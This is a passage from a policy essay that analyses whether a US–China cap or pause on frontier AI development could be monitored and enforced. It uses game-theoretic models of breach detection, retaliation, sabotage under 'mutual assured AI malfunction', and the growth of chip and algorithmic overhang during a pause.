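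The players could also detect a breach immediately, because the rival's current choice was on the screen. The stakes were small, about $17.50 each for a 75-minute session. The students' cooperation is therefore weak evidence about whether a government would resist the temptation to commit a breach that could decide a contest with its main rival, or how it would behave if it had to infer a rival's breach from satellite pictures.

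The results probably transfer best to a mild speed limit, under which a cheater gains a little each month and the other side can speed up in response. They give much less support to the deterrence in Gan's model. The students cooperated because the response came before a defector had gained much. At Gan's minimum level of monitoring, the response usually comes too late, and a party complies only because the bad outcome, when it comes, is bad enough to deter cheating.

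### How far could a secret project get in a month?

A delay in answering a breach does more harm when AI is improving faster. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

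At that rate, the time horizon grows by 21% in one month, 3.2-fold in six months and tenfold in a year. If a leader paused at 27 hours, a follower six months behind would be at about 8.5 hours.

A secret follower like the one in the first table would move more slowly than the trend, because it needs a year to make the progress that the leader made in six months. If its remaining gap is counted in doublings of the time horizon, its first month would lengthen the horizon by about 20%, but its twelfth by only 4%. After six months, its horizon would have reached about 19 hours. Early detection matters more than the single deadline in the basic condition implies, because the follower makes its largest gains at the beginning.

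This calculation treats each doubling as an equal step, which is not always true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the problem is smaller for current models' horizons.

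The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long humans take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too. A 10% error in the doubling time would hardly change the estimate of six months of progress, which would be a factor of between 2.9 and 3.6.

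A more serious objection is that test tasks are tidier than real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied.

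The comparison is indirect because Naam converted scores on another capability index into METR's time horizons. It is still a good reason not to assume that a tenfold longer time horizon means tenfold faster research. If real research improves as slowly as the OpenAI data suggest, a month of secret work achieves less and governments have longer to respond.

Evidence from inside Anthropic points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) interpreted the assessment as showing that AI labor had roughly doubled the pace of research and that a shortage of computing power had not held it back. Davidson added that such a shortage could still slow progress later.

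The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how much a speed-up like this could shorten a response window. If the follower's own research unexpectedly ran twice as fast while the gap and the diffusion rate stayed the same, its catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 8.2. At 2.6 times the speed, it would fall to 6.89 months, which is the critical window even if the leader could respond without delay. A follower with weaker models might get less of a boost from them than Anthropic does, but it would also have a strong reason to use them on a secret project.

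Rivals would struggle to measure this speed-up in each other. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from a public report, saying it could help other developers move faster. It would be very unlikely to show that evidence to a Chinese inspector.

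## What retaliation is available, and would it be carried out?

Detecting a breach in time is of little use unless the other side responds in a way that leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. Responses differ in how fast they work and how much they burden the government that uses them. The speeds in the table are rough and exclude the time a government spends deciding.

| Response | Speed | Cost to the punisher | Effect on the breacher |
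|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming development | Perhaps a month or two to restart | Development costs and the danger of a race | Takes back part of the gain |
| Cutting trade and chip supplies | Days to order, many months to slow a project | Lost sales and countermeasures | Slows the project but leaves it the chips it has |
| Wider sanctions | Weeks to impose, often years to hurt | Lost trade | Adds a cost but leaves the gain |
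| Sabotaging the project | Hours to weeks, after long preparation | Risk of escalation | Delays the project and may remove the gain |
| Military attack | Hours to days | Risk of war, possibly nuclear | May remove the gain and adds heavy costs |

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes a forbidden act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which leaves the offender worse off even if the act succeeds.

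Sanctions only punish a breach, but they can still help to keep a cap. In the running example, a 32% chance that the rival will detect a breach in time and resume development is enough to deter the breach. If the rival also imposed sanctions that lowered the breacher's payoff by 1.0, a 22% chance would be enough. But the sanctions have to do their damage before the breacher wins, because a country with complete strategic control could presumably force others to lift them.

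A cut in chip supplies would affect the project more directly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states could block the fragile supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. But a secret project would keep its existing chips. The follower in the catch-up formula needs 12 months to reach a paused leader. If the leader discovers the project after six months and a cutoff makes the follower's own research a quarter slower, the time remaining rises only from six months to 7.3. A cutoff is also available only to a side that controls something the other needs.

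### Would the injured side resume the race?

A threat to retaliate deters only if carrying it out would be the injured side's best choice after a breach. A rival that expects the injured side to reconsider and do nothing will ignore the threat.

In Gan's model the injured side can resume development, which leads to a race worth R, or keep waiting, which leaves it with S. Gan splits this comparison into what a country recovers by resuming and what it gives up. Resuming pays if

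(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

Here Z is the value of strategic control, χ is the share of control the country can expect in a race, and Y is the value of survival. Developing AI lowers the country's payoff by c, and pausing lowers it by d. The chance of catastrophe is p₁ if one country develops AI and p₂ if both do.

In the running example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4, or 1.2. The right side is 0.6 for the extra development plus 0.2 × 1 for the extra risk to survival, or 0.8. The left side is larger by 0.4, which is the gap between R (1.0) and S (0.6), so the injured side would resume.

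The margin is fairly thin. If a race carried a 53% chance of catastrophe instead of 40%, R would fall to 0.6 and the injured side would have nothing to gain by resuming. Above 53%, the rivals are in a game of chicken, in which the side that breaches first can expect the other to back down.

The danger of a race therefore strengthens the threat of retaliation only up to a point. As the risk rises from 40% toward 53%, a side that breaches the cap has more to lose if the other side resumes, so the chance of detection needed to deter a breach falls from 32% to 27%. Past 53%, monitoring cannot deter a breach, because the other side would prefer to wait even if it detected one.

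A breacher could also try to buy off the response. Suppose it left the other side an eighth of the strategic control. Waiting would then be worth 1.0, the same as racing, and a slightly better offer would tip the balance. The breacher would still get about 2.8, more than the 2.5 it had under the cap. The injured side would have to believe the offer, of course. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine any American promise that would still bind the US once it had a decisive advantage. (Oscar Delaney is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

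In Gan's high-risk case, the leader's threat to resume development is not credible from the start. This case replaces the assumed risks with those from Gan's simulation of AI development, in which the risk of catastrophe is 2.3% with a 36-month mutual pause and 80% with an immediate race. With the other values unchanged, a race is worth −0.2 to each side and waiting is worth at least 0. The leader would therefore not respond to a breakout, and the follower can predict this.

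Safety research continues during the pause and makes a later race less deadly. After 6.1 months, the leader would rather resume than wait, so its threat to do so becomes credible. The rivals can then support the agreement until month 10.4, when the response window becomes too short for any monitoring they would pay for. No credible threat supports the agreement during the first six months. The rivals could do the safety research before relying on the threat, but they would need the threat to keep each other from advancing capabilities during that research.

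A much lower risk doesn't solve the problem. In another of Gan's cases, a race carries a 28% risk, so the threat to resume it is credible from the first day. But the cap then prevents so little harm that the sides will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

The threat of retaliation depends on how quickly a government can restart, as well as on its willingness to do so. In the main example, the cap can last until month 18.9 if a government can restart at once, until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. A government that wanted a credible threat would need to keep its research teams together and its plans ready during the pause, which its rival might mistake for preparation to cheat.

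Gan's leader can only restart at full speed or do nothing. A real government could take a limited step, such as exceeding the ceiling by the same amount as its rival. That threat would be easier to believe because the step is less dangerous than an open race, but the step would also recover less of what the government had lost. Or the government could arrange to resume automatically whenever its monitoring raised an alarm, so that nobody could back down. But 61% of the alarms in the earlier example were false, so an automatic restart would start more races by mistake than in response to a breach.

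### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Sabotage might stop a breach without starting a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for using it, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that no major power would let a rival build a superintelligence. A rival that kept control of the system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not attempt it. The paper expects the attacks to escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centers, and finally to hostilities beyond AI.

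MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could have answered a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. But nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think many comparisons between the two miss the point. For example, a government can fear losing its project even if it would never find out who had wrecked it.

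*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM both as a prediction and as something governments should make more stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that something like MAIM may be the default. Its precedents are Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These show that states sabotage rivals' nuclear programs, but they are weak evidence about the US and China, since Germany was already at war with its saboteurs and none of the three targets could threaten the US with destruction on the scale China can. Sabotage also didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

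Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, taking the US as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence (about 70% likely).
- If so, China will attack, and will delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If China does that, the US will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

The product is about 25%. These are one researcher's judgments, and they probably understate how well the threat could work, because the second claim requires an actual attack. If the US held back because it expected an attack, MAIM would have succeeded without the attack that Delaney's claim requires.

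Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND raised a more basic problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its project whether it halts to avoid sabotage or suffers the sabotage, so it might as well try to finish it.

The running example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose successful sabotage puts both sides back under the cap, and the breacher loses only the 0.6 it spent on extra development. The breacher then ends up with 1.9, compared with 1.0 if the other side had resumed the race. Because sabotage leaves the breacher better off than a race would, it has to succeed more often to deter breaches. It would have to stop at least 54% of them, whereas resuming the race in time after 32% would be enough. If the breacher had wasted only 0.1, sabotage would have to stop at least 88%.

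Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend heavily on defenses, and other states could attack the rival's riskiest methods first, giving it a reason to choose safer ones. These pressures might slow a race, but they would not keep a cap in place.

### Unclear limits and hidden projects

A nuclear attack is easy to recognize. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no equally clear trigger for retaliation, because the US could move toward superintelligence in steps too small for China to treat any one of them as the moment to act. MIRI adds that a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. The model's developers cannot predict exactly how capable it will be, and they can make it more capable after training.

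Hendrycks and Khoja propose a limit at "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research becoming fully autonomous. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact limit. For example, American generals have suggested that the US might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the US power grid.

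That example is less reassuring than it looks, because a national blackout is obvious when it happens, even if nobody has defined the limit. But the automation of AI research has been gradual, and as the critics predicted, no single event marked the doubling in research speed that Davidson inferred at Anthropic.

A cap partly answers this objection, because the parties would agree on a limit beforehand instead of guessing at each other's. It would also help with a circular problem that MIRI finds in MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A cap agreement could include inspections. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at advanced chip production or at the concentration of computing power in data centers. Both are easier to observe, though an earlier limit would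 also delay some of the benefits of AI.

Even with a clear limit, a saboteur has to find the project. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a government could move development underground or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and that protecting it would take much time and effort and make a developer much less competitive. Their reply is persuasive for a country's main projects, but less so for the breach that most threatens a cap, which is a smaller project running on chips that inspectors never counted.

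MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do enough damage. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If a saboteur corrupted a training run, the developer could return to an earlier saved copy. In exercises where players represented the US and China, sabotage commonly slowed both sides, but the essay's author had never seen it stop AI development.

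MIRI therefore concludes that sabotage only delays a rival, which is a weak threat to a state that hopes for world dominance. But a delay may be enough to protect a cap if the injured side also resumes development. In an earlier example, a leader discovered a rival's 12-month project after 11 months and needed two more months to restart, so it was a month too late. If sabotage had set the project back by three months, the leader would have kept its lead. Using both responses is more effective than using either alone, but it works only if the leader is willing to race.

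Defenses may improve too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. Delaney notes that a government that favored MAIM might avoid the highest level of cybersecurity and build its data centers far from cities, so that a rival could disrupt them with less bloodshed. But weaker security also makes it easier to steal models and methods, which could help a follower catch up sooner and leave the leader less time to respond to a breach of the cap.

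### Would a state risk war over a data center?

The victim of sabotage can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which said the US might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide against sabotage because they would rather risk American domination than a nuclear war. The US could make that decision more likely by promising massive retaliation in advance and hardening its data centers. A country planning to break a cap could therefore try to deter its rivals from punishing it with sabotage.

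The problem is worse for military strikes. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other's AI work with near paranoia and might attack because it misread what the other was doing.

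Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A ladder of responses would reduce them by letting a state start with mild measures and show its resolve before anyone fired a missile. They are right that the temptation to attack doesn't depend on anyone adopting a doctrine. Still, their plan asks both sides to keep their projects vulnerable, so either could still attack first in any crisis.

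A rough calculation shows how much the threat depends on the fear of war. Suppose sabotage has a 50% chance of restoring the cap, which is worth 2.5 to the injured side. If it fails, that side resumes development and gets 1.0. With no risk of war, the attempt is worth 1.75, compared with 1.0 for resuming without sabotage. If a war were worth 0, the value Gan's payoffs assign to a catastrophe before costs, sabotage would be the better choice if the chance of war were below 43%. For a government that valued war at −10, the limit would be about 6%.

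The decision to retaliate would also depend on what counts as aggression. Governments now treat training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data center as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes. A signed cap would probably speed up the change, since a government could more easily justify sabotaging a project its rival had promised not to build. A war that had started over something else could also speed it up. Delaney thinks attacks on AI sites in the US would seem less outlandish if the US and China were already fighting over Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make such a war more likely.

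Mazarr instead wants the US and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and harden their own in case the promise is broken. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, make a related proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want a more resilient AI industry and better defenses against AI-enabled weapons, and would not try to limit the pace of development.

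Mazarr's case rests largely on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives one country complete control. If so, a country would gain less by breaking the cap, and a weaker threat of retaliation would be enough to deter it. If he is wrong, hardened and hidden data centers would protect a country that broke the cap just as well as one that kept it. Plan A places each side's data centers within the other's reach, which accepts the opposite risk that a country that kept the cap could be attacked.

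### When keeping the cap brings no protection

Root models what might happen without an agreement. When the US and China choose only once, both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which a breakthrough might produce), repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. In the final version, the shared risks of misuse, misaligned AI, and the spread of the technology accumulate and could lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

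Repetition makes things worse in Root's model, which is surprising because it usually makes cooperation easier. Gan expects repeated renewals to help a pause for that reason. But a lead won in one round can also make the next round easier to win. Gan cites work by the economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas showing that such a lasting advantage can cause conflict even when neither side misjudges the other.

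In MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, the threat of sabotage holds both sides back, whereas in Root's first game the sides sabotage each other because they have failed to cooperate. The threat of sabotage supports a cap only if a state that complies is safe from attack. If China expected American sabotage whether or not it kept the cap, keeping it would not make China any safer.

A leader might well be tempted to sabotage a compliant rival to widen its lead, especially if it could do so secretly. An anonymous attack may deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but the victim can't tell whether it is being punished for a suspected breach or just held back. Under a cap, an openly declared response to a stated violation would be more useful, though more likely to provoke retaliation.

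### Acting before the rival finishes

Hunter Ash's objection to deterrence was that a state cannot respond to a rival's superintelligence once it works. Mazarr similarly argues that under MAIM, a side that finishes before its rival strikes could then prevent the strike. These are good reasons to give up on retaliation after completion, but they don't rule out an earlier response. Even if building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, building it takes time, and a rival can interrupt the work.

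How much time a rival would have to retaliate is in dispute. MIRI reports that some people think automated research could plausibly move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections the step from fully automated research to superintelligence takes months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. A government that first had to find the project, confirm the evidence and decide whether to risk a war might have much less time to act.

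Nuclear weapons could still protect the slower side afterwards. Delaney notes that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole arsenal, and dozens of warheads might survive. This could deter an attempt at conquest, but it would do little to protect the cap, because few governments would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a model their rival had trained but not yet used.

The time left also determines which responses a government can use. If it discovers a breach a year before completion, it can wait for a second alarm, restart its own research and cut off supplies. With six weeks left, sanctions are useless and a restart may come too late. Only sabotage or a military attack could work in time, and a government would be least willing to order those on evidence that might be wrong. This strongly supports MIRI's earlier limits. The further a ceiling is below the decisive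 level, the more likely a mild response, which the breacher can believe would be carried out, will also be fast enough.

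## Does a cap become harder to keep the longer it lasts?

Two rivals might be able to keep a cap in its first year but not in its third, even if neither has cheated and the gap between their models hasn't changed. The chips and methods for building better models may still have improved. Overhang is the computing power, methods and data that accumulate under a cap and would allow a sudden jump in capabilities if a party broke it.

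### What builds up under a cap

Factories keep making chips, and each generation does more work than the last. Researchers find methods that get the same results with less computation. Companies collect data, including records of how people use the permitted models. More people learn how to build advanced systems, as long as someone employs them to do it. The form of the cap determines which of these resources keep growing.

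| What the cap limits | Chips | Methods | Data | Trained staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (a ceiling or a ban) | Grow | Grow, through work on cheaper permitted models | Grow | Grow |
| Speed of improvement | Grow | Grow, but some go into new models | Grow | Grow |
| All capability research (a pause) | Grow | Nearly stop, if inspectors can enforce the pause | Grow, through use of existing models | Stay level or drift away |
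| Computation per training run | Grow | Grow | Grow | Grow |
| Total stock of chips | Stop | Grow | Grow | Grow |

### How fast chips and methods are improving

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Josh You, 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). It puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold, when capacity surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If sales keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow toward that rate.

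These figures may understate what the chips can do for research. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agents did most of the work in a secret project, the higher figure would better indicate how quickly its workforce could grow.

Methods may be improving even faster than chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then estimated how quickly the training computation needed to reach a given level fell. Their central estimate is a factor of six each year, but the range runs from no fall to a factor of 50, largely because they could isolate the effect of computation in only three families of models.

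*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's governance team, estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A secret follower would also be trying to match an existing level.

Progress may have sped up since those data were collected. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers refine the model further. More computation also lowers this loss, so better methods may explain only part of the change.

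Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

### Why a limit on training computation loosens

Suppose two countries agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ operations. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 for frontier models without a limit, so the agreement would cut the pace roughly in half. When they convert these rates to METR's measure, time horizons would still triple each year, instead of growing 7.6-fold.

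To hold capability constant, the countries would have to divide the limit each year by the factor by which methods had improved. The table shows the limit they would need. The threefold rate comes from earlier work by Ho and colleagues, which covered 2012 to 2023.

| Years after the agreement | Methods improve 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
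| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ |

After five years, the limits in the outer columns differ by a factor of more than 4,000, so negotiators who disagreed about the rate would have a lot to argue over at each review.

A falling limit is also harder to enforce. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 chips three months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, then after two years about 900 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. Inspectors could miss 900 chips much more easily than 32,000.

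American regulators have a similar problem with fixed thresholds. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) thinks Anthropic's disclosure of how little computation its models used is bad news for Plan A. Plan A would make algorithmic advances public because every cluster large enough to exploit them would be under inspection. If frontier models need so little computation, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to exploit those advances too. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only most of Anthropic's models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

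Developers also need far more computation for the experiments that show them how to train a model than for the final training run, so a small hidden cluster could repeat a known recipe more easily than invent one. That makes backslashN's worry most serious for an agreement under which training recipes are published.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Better pretraining methods would not loosen such a limit, because they would lower the loss. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. It also reports Anthropic's concern that laboratories held back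 by such a limit would get more out of reinforcement learning and use the time to find better ways to train.

### How the response window shrinks

A pause on all capability research avoids much of this, since neither side is supposed to be improving its methods, but chips still accumulate. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whether or not the countries pause, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. A secret project that begins a year into the pause can therefore research twice as fast as one that begins on the first day.

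The table shows how this affects a follower that starts six months behind. The gap between the two countries' models is the same in every row.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the cap after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

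At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below the critical window of 6.89 months, and the parties will no longer pay for enough monitoring to deter a breach. By month 24, that monitoring would cost each side 1.8, more than the 1.5 each side saves by keeping the cap instead of racing.

Gan concludes that the visible gap is a poor measure of the time left to respond. A government that needs up to ten months to detect and answer a breach would be safe at the start of the pause, but from about month seven the follower could catch up before the government acted.

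Catch-up time falls more slowly than computing power grows. By month 24 the follower has 16 times as much computing power, but its catch-up time has only halved, because extra chips do not help it learn from the leader any faster. If a follower relied entirely on its own research, its catch-up time would fall from 6.0 months to 1.7.

### How much the date can move

Gan's other scenarios give very different dates. Each row below changes one part of the main scenario, except the last three, which describe rivals with equal models and equal computing power.

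| Scenario | Last month the cap is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main scenario | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed instead of 13% | 8.0 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power but is six months behind | Never |
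| Equal rivals, decisive lead takes 9 months to build | 5.7 |
| Equal rivals, decisive lead takes 12 months | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, decisive lead takes 18 months | 22.8 |

(The planned pause lasts 36 months. With monitoring at half the cost, the cap remains supportable until month 31.8, after which the pause would end before a secret project could catch up.)

Equal rivals have no gap to close, so a breach becomes decisive only once it has built a large enough lead. If that would take Δ months from the start of the pause, a project that begins after d months needs

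w(d) = (12 / ln 2) × ln[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)]

months. The factor 2^(−d/12) is there because research speed doubles each year. With Δ at 12, the window shrinks from 12 months to 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two.

A lead in capability can make up for a smaller advantage in computing power. When the follower learns nothing from the leader and has equal computing power, a cap can start only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead. The minimum lead falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half the leader's computing power, and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter.

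These variations suggest that a cap between the United States and China would stop being supportable earlier than in the main scenario. Parrack's estimate would give China a third of America's research speed in the model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China, which implies that China's speed would be slightly higher, at 37% of America's. Interpolating between Gan's results puts the end of a supportable cap between months four and six.

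### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Plan A would pause development from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the cap can last in Gan's main scenario. If the model's equations are extended to month 60, the catch-up time falls to about one month. Even if monitoring cost half as much, the pause would last only about three years.

Plan A differs from Gan's scenario in ways that would move the date both earlier and later. Plan A's pause comes at a much higher level of capability, where the same chips could do research up to ten times as fast, so a secret project would need less time. But Plan A's joint control of chips would force a secret project to rely on hidden ones, whereas Gan's follower can use its country's whole growing supply. If the hidden stock did not grow, neither would the project's computing power, so the catch-up time would not fall. Plan A's success therefore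 depends heavily on keeping control of chip production for the full five years.

Gan assumes that computing power grows fourfold a year, which is faster than the growth Epoch AI has measured in raw capacity. A simplified version of Gan's model reproduces the original end date to within a few days. With slower growth, it puts the end of the cap at about month 21 if computing power doubles every seven months and about month 26 if it doubles every nine.

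Better training methods would bring the date forward again. The model assumes that neither country improves its methods during the pause. That would be hard to guarantee, because researchers working on safety or on cheaper ways to serve customers may also discover better training methods. If better methods made each chip four times as useful for research every year, the effect would be about the same as computing power doubling every three months, and the cap would last only until month 10.9.

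The model also keeps the four payoffs and the price of monitoring fixed throughout the pause, and it gives the follower 12 months to answer a breach by the leader. If growing computing power shortened the follower's response time too, the main scenario could end at month 12.4. These dates are less reliable than the general result that the same capability gap provides less and less time as long as the computing power available to a secret project keeps growing.

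### Ways to make a cap last longer

The most direct remedy is to cap the stock of chips. In Gan's model, catch-up time stays constant if computing power does. The cap would have to account for the chips' performance as well as their number, since computing power would otherwise keep growing as new chips replaced old ones. It would also be expensive, because companies use the same chips to serve customers, so the cap would restrict services that a pause in research would not affect.

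The parties could instead limit the computing power that goes into research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

With the same amount of labor, a tenfold cut in computing power for experiments would slow improvement in methods to about 35% of its former pace. Companies could keep serving customers, but inspectors would have to tell experiments apart from ordinary use, and a party that broke the agreement could immediately switch the chips serving its customers to research.

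Scheduled increases openly use up some of the overhang. In Gan's model, a leader can stay ahead of a racing follower indefinitely by devoting 0.86% of its computing power to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. But at about that share, the follower eventually almost catches up, leaving the leader no time to respond. If the leader devotes 5% to capability research and 25% to safety research, the catch-up time never falls below 4.5 months. A useful schedule would therefore have to allow capability research well above the 0.86% minimum.

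Pachocki would tie each increase in the cap to progress in understanding and monitoring AI, so that a laboratory could not cross a limit just because a date had passed. This would give safety research time to catch up, but nobody can say how long each step will take, and the overhang could grow considerably while the parties waited for a milestone.

A faster response helps most late in a pause. An agreement could require more frequent or more intrusive inspections each year, so that the time allowed for finding and answering a breach fell from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Over those two years, the parties would need to double the rate at which they found breaches, which might be hard if better AI methods were also making hidden projects smaller.

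The matched safety research described earlier extends Gan's date to month 25.5. In the simulation of a 36-month pause, it lowers the risk of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%, because the follower would otherwise do less safety research than the leader. Gan applies the same proportional cut, about a third, to the game's 10% risk. A safer cap is worth more to both sides, which shortens the critical window from 6.89 months to 5.44.

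Each percentage point taken off the game's 10% risk adds about two months to the cap. That gain would disappear if verifying the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%. Matched safety research and monitoring at half the cost could together sustain a long pause for about three and a half years. So a five-year pause would still need some control over the growth of computing power.

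### Would ending a pause cause a sudden jump?

In Gan's model, a cap becomes harder to keep the longer it lasts. Development that takes 18 months at full speed would take 3.6 months after a three-year pause and about one month after a five-year pause. That would leave little time to notice problems in one AI model before building the next.

In the model, longer pauses are nevertheless safer. A race from the start carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, which falls to 27% after a 12-month mutual pause and 7% after 24 months, because safety research continues while capabilities do not advance. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's project. If the other project remains dangerous until it too is complete, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%.

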